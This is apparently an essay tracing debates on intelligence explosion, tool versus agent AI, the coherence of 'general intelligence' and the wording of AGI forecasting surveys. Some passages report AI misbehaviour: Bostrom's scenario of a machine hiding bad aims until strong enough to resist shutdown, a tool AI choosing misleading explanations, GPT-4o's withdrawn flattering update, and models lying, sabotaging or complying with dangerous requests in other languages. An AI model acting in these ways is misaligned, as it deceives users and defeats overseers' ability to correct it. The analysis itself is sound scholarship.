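Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest. The qualification is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion harder to refute. If no intelligence explosion has happened by 2400, a supporter can still attribute that to a defeater. A disaster or a ban would leave evidence, but a lack of interest would be harder to tell apart from a lack of ability.

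To support premise 1, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it on a computer, and that a good enough emulation would count as AI. He also argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too.

A method that produces a human-level machine might be unable to produce anything more intelligent, so for premise 2 Chalmers assumed that the first AI will come from an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because making an accurate copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Emulation therefore supports premise 1 better than premise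 2, although emulated researchers on fast hardware might find an extendible method sooner. Chalmers thought that programming and machine learning were likely to be extendible. This difference matters to the 2008 debate because Hanson expected emulations to come first, while Yudkowsky expected programmed AI.

Premise 3 repeats the step from AI to AI+ many times. It depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent designers can design correspondingly more intelligent successors. It also requires that further improvements remain possible, since a method that worked for two generations may fail at the third. The proportionality thesis does not specify how long each generation takes. It could be true even if each generation took forty years to build the next, which would be too slow to count as an explosion. The premise's claim about speed is entirely in the phrase "soon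 after", and it needs separate support.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky tried to turn the argument into an economics problem by asking how much additional thinking ability a system gets back when it invests its thinking in improving itself. He borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If k had been below 1, the reaction would have died out.

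He sketched three cases. If k is below 1, self-improvement slows and stops. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which was roughly how he understood Hanson's position. If k is far above 1 and returns arrive quickly, the first system to pass the threshold gets far ahead of everyone else.

Minds have no clear equivalent of the neutrons that a physicist can count. Yudkowsky usually defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to hit small targets in many fields without using much computing power. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", he set this definition aside because target size does not correspond closely to anything in the historical record. He instead pointed to "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains" and left the definition open, as an early scientist might point at a fire before knowing what burning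 is.

This was a fair defence against critics who try to win the argument by choosing a definition. Yudkowsky mentions one definition of self-improvement that requires an isolated program to grow in Kolmogorov complexity, which it can do only extremely slowly. A machine that failed this test could still design dangerous technology. But pointing at something does not supply a unit for measuring it, and without a unit nobody can tell whether k is 0.9 or 1.1. In the paper, an imagined hostile critic asks, "Who measures this difficulty of which you speak?" Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case. If researchers thought a million times faster, a year's thinking would take them 31 seconds, and it would be odd to expect their next computer chip to take the usual eighteen months. This makes it plausible that faster minds would speed up progress, but it doesn't show by how much.

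To move the dispute forward, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down curves relating effort to results, say which of them history has already ruled out, and put the rival curves into a common model. He expected this to settle a few yes-or-no questions but not to give precise dates. He also acknowledged a weakness in one argument on his own side, that a superintelligence might find possibilities no human has thought of. An argument from unknown possibilities is impossible to defeat and therefore "insensitive to reality", and he said his case was supposed to stand without it.

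### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dispute to a much wider audience. He now defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and said it could come from greater speed, many minds working together, or minds of better quality. His 1998 definition had excluded organisations, but the new one allowed a sufficiently capable collective to count. He called the passage from roughly human level to far beyond it a takeoff, and classed it as fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries.

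His formula was:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimization power grows as the system improves. He thought recalcitrance might be low at that stage, for instance because a single missing insight had been delaying progress, or because the machine could quickly read what people had written or run on more computers. He concluded that a takeoff would probably be explosive if it happened at all, and that one project might then gain a decisive lead.

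Anyone with access to a laboratory's records can measure part of optimization power in advance by counting the researchers, their hours and their computing budget. Weighting the effort by quality is harder, especially after the crossover, because the quality of the machine's work depends on its intelligence, which the formula is supposed to predict.

The obvious way to measure recalcitrance is to divide the effort by the improvement that followed, but a number calculated this way will always fit Bostrom's formula. If progress is slow, recalcitrance is high by definition. Physicists also define electrical resistance as a ratio, voltage divided by current, but Ohm's law adds the testable claim that in many materials this ratio stays the same when the voltage changes. Bostrom's formula makes no such claim, and he expected recalcitrance to vary. To test the formula, a forecaster would have to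 estimate how recalcitrance has changed so far, predict how it will change next, and wait to see whether the prediction was right.

### How fast, and on what scale?

A simple equation shows why the trend in recalcitrance matters so much:

dI/dt = c × I^a

Here I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, c sets the initial pace, and a says how strongly present intelligence feeds future growth. Suppose that the system does all its own design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, a is 1. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, a is 0.5, and if it falls with the square root of I, a is 1.5. With I starting at 1 and c at 0.1 a year, the results are:

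| Years | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.103 | 1.105 | 1.108 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | No finite value |

After 20 years the first system has quadrupled, the second has grown about 7.4 times, and the third has gone to infinity. No real machine can reach infinity, so in practice the third column means that growth continues until something outside the equation stops it. After one year the three differ by about half a per cent, so telling them apart from early data would require a very precise measure of intelligence.

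They would also need to defend the choice of measure. If a researcher reports the natural logarithm of I instead of I, the middle column reads 0 at the start, 1 after ten years and 2 after twenty. The exponential curve becomes a straight line that rises by 0.1 a year, although the machine is the same. Infinite growth is still infinite on a logarithmic scale, but other changes of scale can make it finite. If the researcher reports I ÷ (1 + I), which behaves like a test score with a maximum of 1, the third system goes from 0.5 to 0.8 in ten years and then slowly approaches 1.

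The proportionality thesis has the same problem. Chalmers later restated it, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, as the claim that an increase in intelligence brings an increase of the same size in the intelligence of the systems that can be designed. A series that begins 100, 110 continues with 120 if the sizes are differences, which makes the growth linear, or with 121 if they are ratios, which makes it exponential. The choice between them depends on what a point of intelligence means.

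In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found that writers on the singularity had claimed that quantities as different as intelligence, computation per dollar, economic output and the density of energy flow were accelerating. A graph of one of these quantities is weak evidence about another. Eden also recalled that in 2009 it was still unclear which arguments the critics were attacking.

Changing the scale used to measure intelligence does not change when a machine achieves a particular feat. If it designs a working chip factory in year 10, that date is the same on every scale. A claim about an intelligence explosion therefore needs either a defined scale and a reason for using it, or a list of feats and the time between them. Yudkowsky's forecast of decades of technology within weeks is of the second kind, so it is bolder and easier to test than the statement that intelligence will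 grow exponentially.

### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet rejected the idea of one general power and argued that intelligence is always specialised for a situation. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not do well, and people with extremely high IQs do not usually achieve extraordinary things, because their circumstances limit them. He argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that improvement comes from civilisation as a whole rather than from individual brains designing better ones. He also cited a theorem showing that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of solving them is better than any other.

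Yudkowsky replied that the theorem has little force because real-world problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. They share regularities, and a mind that is good at finding them can be good at many things, which is why people with roughly the brains of Stone Age hunters could reach the Moon. Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to dismiss, but it counts mostly against a lone machine that starts from nothing, and an AI can use the books and tools that civilisation has already produced. A large population of AI systems could also form its own institutions, and their growth would look more like Hanson's scenario than Yudkowsky's.

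Chollet added that science is already a self-improving system, and that exponentially growing effort has produced only roughly steady progress. In 2013, Yudkowsky had said much the same of many fields, and called himself a "true cynic" about it. He suspected that social factors were diluting each new researcher's contribution, while Chollet thought bottlenecks and diminishing returns were natural to any such system. If Yudkowsky was right, machines that coordinate better than scientists might escape the slowdown. The observation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and calling progress "steady" again requires some way of scoring discoveries.

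In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that a claim of long, accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, which he does not find in Chalmers or Bostrom. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow, apart from the falling research productivity described earlier. One reason is that a process can go no faster than its bottlenecks allow. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of research instantly, but the remaining tenth, such as running experiments and building chips, took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. Defenders can reply that this would still fit a decade of progress into a year, and that clever researchers look for ways around bottlenecks. But a tenfold speed-up is not yet a runaway one, and Thorstad can reasonably ask for evidence that the remaining tenth will shrink.

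He also points to physical limits on computing. These rule out the infinite value in the table, but they may lie far above the human level. Yudkowsky calculated that physics would allow thought at least a million times faster than the brain's, so a machine could reach these limits and still be far beyond human control.

Thorstad's argument from sublinear returns is more damaging. In several fields, including chess, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. In chess, this is partly due to the Elo rating scale, on which a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a thousandfold increase in computing power added 400 points, it would multiply that ratio by ten. This is a bigger improvement than the linear gain in rating suggests, but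 it is still small relative to the increase in computing power.

According to Yudkowsky, the later chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power. Human programmers made that improvement, so it shows that better software design can produce large gains, but it doesn't show that a chess program could have found them itself.

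## Narrow AI, tools and services as objections to AI risk, 2012 to 2025

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom argued mainly about how fast a machine's power could grow. Other critics doubted that anyone would build the kind of machine they had in mind. Some expected AI to remain a set of tools and services under human direction. Others thought that general AI was centuries away, or that the idea made no sense. In each case, people relied partly on the distinction between narrow and general AI to decide whose worries deserved attention.

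### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. One of his main objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to follow it.

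Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as a change to one instruction. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action and its likely results. Since programmers can usually separate these steps, he thought they could build a "tool-AGI" that was highly capable but had no reason to trick anyone. He thought this should be the default picture of AGI, because practically all existing software could run as a tool. People could even run a tool-AGI's self-improvement process for a fixed number of rounds to get a better tool.

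Karnofsky was worried about agents. He imagined an AGI whose makers believed they had given it good goals, and supposed that a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the argument that it was safe. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

Karnofsky also noticed that a paper often cited in support of the institute's view defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them. Anyone who starts from that definition has assumed that AI will be an agent. But Karnofsky's own definition has a similar fault. By his definition, a tool has no motive to deceive, so a program that manipulated its users would not count as a tool. This leaves open whether anyone can build a very powerful system that meets the definition.

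Yudkowsky replied that the design sounded simple in English but would be hard to program. The program would have to work out what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan. He was particularly worried about the explanation, because if a program proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check why it would work. Designers could require plans that users understand, but then the program would be choosing its words for their effect on the user, and misleading words might score better. He concluded that building a safe adviser would take much the same research as building a safe agent.

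He also doubted that software naturally works by giving advice. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a person is slow and often adds little.

In a 2016 essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen extended this economic argument, writing that a company that waits for human approval will lose business to one that lets its AI act. Gwern added that agents are likely to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up.

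### Drexler's services

Karnofsky had imagined one tool with general ability. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that generality need not belong to any single system. He defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A large collection of AI services could have this ability if some of them developed new services. For example, if no existing service could design bridges, the development services would build and test one that could. Drexler called such a collection comprehensive AI services (CAIS), and wrote in his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that the "C" serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI.

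The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translation program might know a great deal about history and engineering and still be a service, because it would use that knowledge to translate the text and then stop.

Drexler's view resembles Hanson's view of intelligence as many tools, but Drexler thought that improvement could be fast and recursive. He assumed that advances in AI will speed up every human task, and concluded that they will speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption. If Drexler was right, step 2 of the standard risk argument could happen without any single machine that qualifies as AGI, as it also could with Yudkowsky's seed AI.

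His disagreement with Bostrom and Yudkowsky was mostly about step 4. He thought people could manage the choices such systems might make, and he worried more about how people might use them. He also expected the services to make dangerous agents easier to build.

Drexler's definition is hard to test, though his more specific expectations are easier to check. He expected services to become "asymptotically" comprehensive, getting ever closer to covering every task, but he set no point at which they would count as general. He also presented CAIS as both a description of how AI was developing and advice on how to develop it. If companies build one powerful agent instead, he can reply that they ignored the advice.

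### What arrived

| Author | Expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The most capable AI can give advice and leave the action to people | Great ability turns out to require action |
| Yudkowsky | A powerful adviser needs much the same safety work as an agent | Advisers become powerful and stay honest without special training |
| Gwern | Agents displace tools because they are cheaper to use and learn better | Tools keep pace in both ability and sales |
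| Drexler | Distinct systems with bounded tasks together cover nearly everything | One system does most tasks as well as the specialists |

The chatbots of 2022 and early 2023 looked much like Karnofsky's tools. They had acquired broad knowledge by learning to predict text, and they answered questions without taking other actions. Their breadth should have surprised anyone who thought that general ability required an agent. Unlike Google Maps, though, a language model has no list of scored options for the user to inspect, and its explanation of an answer may not describe how it produced the answer.

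Developers soon turned language models from tools into agents. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and before the end of the month a developer had published Auto-GPT, a program that let the model set itself tasks and attempt them. It worked poorly, but by 2025 several companies sold agents that could browse the web, edit software and run it. Karnofsky was right that a programmer can leave out the instruction to act, but this also means that someone else can easily add it.

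Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well. The argument about learning has a mixed record, because language models got most of their breadth from text they did not choose. From 2024, developers made large gains in mathematics and programming by also rewarding models for successful reasoning and use of software, which is closer to what Gwern had in mind.

The chatbots also needed a lot of training to be honest and harmless, as Yudkowsky would have expected. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. The company had given more weight to users' approval, and people often approve of flattery. Drexler had allowed for this too, warning that competition might favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

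Drexler overestimated how specialised AI systems would be. He expected translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to need largely distinct systems, but a single language model can translate, prove theorems and write software. He acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems. He was right that companies would pool data, train models centrally and release copies that mostly stay fixed while people use them. AI has also contributed to AI research in the way he described, through many separate tasks rather than through a program that rewrites itself.

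### Far away or incoherent?

Between 2015 and 2017, several well-known technologists told the public not to worry about superintelligence. Some said it was too far away to matter, and others said the idea was confused. Critics often combined these claims, but they need different evidence and don't fit together well, because saying that general intelligence is centuries away assumes that the term means something.

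In an early 2015 interview, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). He said the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he did not know how to work on it productively. A year later, he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

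Ng's evidence came from machine translation. Programs had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read far less. He inferred that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Language models have since closed most of the gap in quality, though they still need far more text than a person does. Ng had identified a difference in learning efficiency, which is how Chollet defines intelligence, but that difference was a poor predictor of how well programs would eventually translate.

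Ng also gave a reason to distrust his own timescale. In a short answer headed *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote that researchers all hoped for a breakthrough but none could predict when it would come. Someone who believes this can reasonably say that he sees no path to dangerous AI, but not that dangerous AI is centuries away.

Another weakness of the Mars comparison is that people are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, a reply quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

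In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of a leading AI society when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who answered expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

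In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that the survey had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. They added that 75% of the respondents expected superintelligence eventually, and that most people do not ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. Their objection is sound, and the survey is also uninformative about dates, since "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000. Its "never" option is ambiguous too, because a respondent could have chosen it either because the task was too hard or because the concept made no sense.

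In 2020, Etzioni offered signs that human-level AI might be approaching that were easier to check, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities, but only within limited areas. People can argue about whether that counts as "fully" self-driving, but the argument is about what actual cars can do.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made both kinds of claim in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He borrowed Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for words that carry many meanings, such as "learning", which can refer to using chopsticks, memorising a tune or finding one's way around a city. When people read that a machine has learned something, they tend to imagine that it learned as a person would and gained the abilities a person would have gained. Brooks also complained that people told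 him he did not understand how powerful AGI would be. He argued that if nobody knows a technology's limits, its advocates can claim any power for it and no one can refute them.

Brooks was clearer than most sceptics about what a machine would have to do. He observed that a program able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" could not answer questions such as how far a person can throw a Frisbee, or whether a three-month-old could play. This was true of programs in 2017, but by 2023 models that accept both pictures and text could answer such questions. On 1 January 2018 Brooks also published a list of predictions about technology with dates attached, and he has scored himself against it every year since.

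Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, attacked the concept of general intelligence more directly in 2017. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that human minds are not general-purpose either. He was right that mice, people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. But a machine could still outperform people at planning, persuasion, programming and science, and the argument for AI risk depends on little more than that.

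### LeCun and Hassabis

The claim that general intelligence is incoherent returned in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He used "general" to mean that a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that brains and today's large AI models roughly meet this definition.

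LeCun replied with a calculation that assumes the optic nerve has a million fibres, each carrying a 0 or a 1. A visual task, such as recognising a face, assigns a yes or a no to each of the 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks. If the brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it can be arranged in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways. The brain could therefore perform only a vanishingly small share of the tasks.

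The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of those tasks are random lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want to learn. Nothing could meet LeCun's standard for "general", while Hassabis's is too low to be much use, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also run any learning program, given enough time. Neither standard separates a system that can do most human work from one that can only play chess.

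LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and Chalmers's method of elimination supports him. Without the word "general", both sides can agree that people learn an impressive range of skills and would be hopeless at most conceivable tasks. LeCun has also long expected machines to eventually surpass people in every area where people are intelligent. He doubts that language models will get there, which is a substantive disagreement with many developers, and he thinks people will be able to control such machines. His claim that general intelligence does not exist supports neither view, and he has separate reasons for his view about control.

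### The AI effect and its mirror image

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the "AI effect". John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is said to have complained that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more.

Chess is the standard case. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After Deep Blue won in 1997, commentators attributed its success to brute force, and Brooks later wrote that neither it nor the Go program AlphaGo knew what a game was. They were right to call these programs narrow, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Hofstadter's prediction had failed, and it was reasonable to conclude that chess requires less general ability than people had thought.

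The AI effect becomes a fault when nothing a machine does could change the critic's mind. Critics could no longer object that the system did only one task once language models arrived, so some objected to the mechanism instead and said that the models merely predict the next word. This fairly describes how the models first learn, but it supports a claim about their limits only if the critic also names something that a next-word predictor will not be able to do.

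When somebody points out that current AI systems mostly do as they are told, some risk advocates answer that these systems are not yet general or powerful enough to be dangerous. Bostrom gave the best-known version of this answer in 2014. He argued that a machine with bad aims might behave well while it was weak, because bad behaviour would get it shut down, and turn on people only once it was strong enough to win. Such a machine is possible, so good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. But if good behaviour counts for nothing until a system is superintelligent, the only decisive test would come when it is too late to act on the result.

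The same advocates often cite lies or sabotage by current models as warnings. They can partly defend giving failures more weight than successes, since one clear failure refutes the claim that training reliably produces honest models, while a thousand successes do not prove it. Still, anyone who raises their estimate of the risk after each failure should lower it at least a little when a model passes a hard test it could have failed.

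### Can anyone test a system without a scope?

In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that AGI is too broad in scope to be tested adequately for safety. They wrote that engineers test a product against a specification, which sets out what it is for, the conditions in which it should work and the failures that are unacceptable. For a bridge, this includes a maximum load. They argued that a system meant to do anything for anyone has no such specification. They concluded that attempts to build AGI are inherently unsafe and that developers should build systems with a defined scope.

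Gebru and Torres reject most talk of superintelligence and human extinction, but they agree with Yudkowsky that nobody should be building AGI now. Gebru has also argued that warnings about extinction divert attention from harms that AI already causes, much as Ng said that policymakers were spending resources on "a phantom". Swoboda and colleagues examine one version of this complaint, that such warnings increase hype and investment. They find no evidence for it and suggest more simply that ChatGPT attracted both the investment and the worry. The argument about testing does not depend on that complaint.

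Companies have released broad systems anyway, and both they and government institutes test them. Testers can measure specific abilities, such as whether a model helps novices make a pathogen or how often it breaks into a practice computer network, without listing everything else it can do. Medical exams are similar, since none covers every situation a doctor will face.

The comparison with doctors is imperfect, because examiners know roughly what else a person who passes can do. Brooks's warning about inferring competence from performance also applies to safety tests, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in another language, or behave well in a short conversation but badly in a long one. Testers can show that a broad system is dangerous in a particular use, but Gebru and Torres are right that testers cannot certify it as safe in every use. Developers make that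 the relevant standard when they advertise a system for every use.

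## How survey wording and forecasting questions moved the dates, 2011 to 2026

Etzioni asked about superintelligence and let people choose among four answers. In most surveys, AI researchers instead give a year, or the chance that an event will happen by a given year. The question has to describe the event, and fairly small changes in the description have moved the answers by decades.

In 2011 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published a survey of 21 people at a conference on AGI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that these people gave a machine even odds of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (convincing people in conversation that it is human) by 2040 and doing Nobel-standard research by 2045. A journalist could have reported any of these years as the date of "human-level AI".

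### Most professions or every task

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because respondents might associate them with a particular group. They used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), for a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" referred to professions on a list or to the professions that most people work in. A machine that could drive, clean, sell and type might be able to do the jobs of much of the workforce but only a small share of the listed professions.

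Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. The mean was 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none before 2012. The 72 respondents from AGI conferences had a median of 2040, while the 29 from a list of the most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only those 29 were leading experts. The two groups disagreed more about whether machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The conference-goers gave this a 90% chance, and the most-cited authors gave it 50%.

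Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the term HLMI but made its definition much stricter. Their 2016 survey changed "most professions" to "every task" and required unaided machines to do the work both better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues pointed out that the easier definitions in earlier surveys should have produced earlier dates. Those surveys did give earlier dates than the 2016 survey, in which 352 machine-learning researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061.

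The stricter wording may explain only part of those 21 years, because the respondents were different too. The difference is 11 years when the comparison includes only the most-cited authors. A 2019 survey also gives reason to doubt how much the wording mattered. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it asked about machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier than "every task", yet Hadshar's comparison of published forecasts gives the resulting date as 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Many respondents may have pictured human-level AI in general terms and paid little attention to the threshold.

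### 2047 or 2116

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. They asked 1,714 of them about HLMI, using the 2016 definition with an added instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". With the same instruction, they asked 774 about the "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

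| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, so the predicted date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. In the 2023 survey, it was 69 years later. The researchers randomly chose which version of the question each expert saw, so the gap probably comes from the wording rather than from a difference of opinion between two groups of experts.

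Grace and colleagues do not know which difference between the questions was responsible. Only the HLMI version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that might be among the last to go. They may have thought more about robots or, despite the instruction, about whether employers would really replace everyone. The 2116 date could be the more considered estimate if thinking through particular jobs made people notice obstacles, but if they were thinking about adoption, they were answering a different question.

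Even specialists can misread the survey question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND Corporation review of forecasting methods, describes the later date as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey had told respondents to ignore deployment.

AI researcher is the most relevant occupation for the standard risk argument, because step 2 requires AI that can do AI research. In the 2016 survey, the median date for automating that job ranged from 2096 among respondents who had studied in Europe to about 2140 among those who had studied in North America. But the date in the same survey for "every task", which includes AI research, was 2061. A reader trying to estimate when recursive self-improvement might become possible could have used either answer.

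The forecasts also depended on how the researchers asked for a date. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and half gave its chance of arriving within certain numbers of years. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight. They also fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The 2047 forecast is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the median of the years respondents gave.

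The figures are also old. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, listed no newer wave among its posts up to October 2025, and the RAND review treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. People who quote 2047 in late 2026 are quoting researchers' views from about a year after ChatGPT's release. The date moved thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it has probably moved again since.

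### The two Metaculus questions

Each question on the forecasting site Metaculus has resolution criteria, written rules that decide how it is settled. These should reduce the problem of wording, since forecasters can look up exactly what they are predicting. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, January 2020) set four conditions for "weakly general" AI. A later question about "general" AI set four harder ones. For both questions, a single, integrated system has to meet all four conditions.

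| Question | Condition | Difficulty in settling it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest has ended |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Little, as anyone can run the test |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Developers seldom disclose their training data |
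| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Easy to score, but few developers have a reason to try |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine | Somebody has to build a convincing impostor |
| General | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions | It needs robot hands as well as software |
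| General | Average 90% on a large question-and-answer dataset, with at least 75% in every subject | Some of the questions are faulty |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a 2021 programming test at the first attempt | Developers have moved on to newer tests |

Researchers who checked the dataset in 2024 found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so a system that knew virology well could score below 75%.

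The Loebner condition shows how a forecasting question can stay open after the relevant ability exists. According to a 2023 post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, each judge in the old finals questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and later discontinued the contest, so somebody would have to stage a similar one for the condition to be met.

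A very capable system could also fail by giving answers that most people wouldn't know. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably have no idea, so an exact answer would look suspicious. Judges would also recognise the style in which commercial chatbots refuse some requests, such as one for instructions to make a chemical weapon. Their developers could perhaps train one to imitate an ordinary, rather ignorant person, but they have little commercial reason to.

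A forecaster who expects this can sensibly give a late date for "weakly general" AI while thinking that the underlying ability is already here. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Manifold's prediction-market copy of the harder question, can be settled in three ways. Somebody can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, its developers can credibly state that it would, or the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The last two don't require a public test, but a system that meets the conditions must still exist. If no company builds a system that can pass as human, the question stays open however much science AI models can do.

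The conditions could also be too easy. The longest conversation or exam in either list takes a few hours, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to manage a month-long project. Metaculus would count such a system as "general AI" even though it couldn't replace most office workers, let alone do the AI research in step 2.

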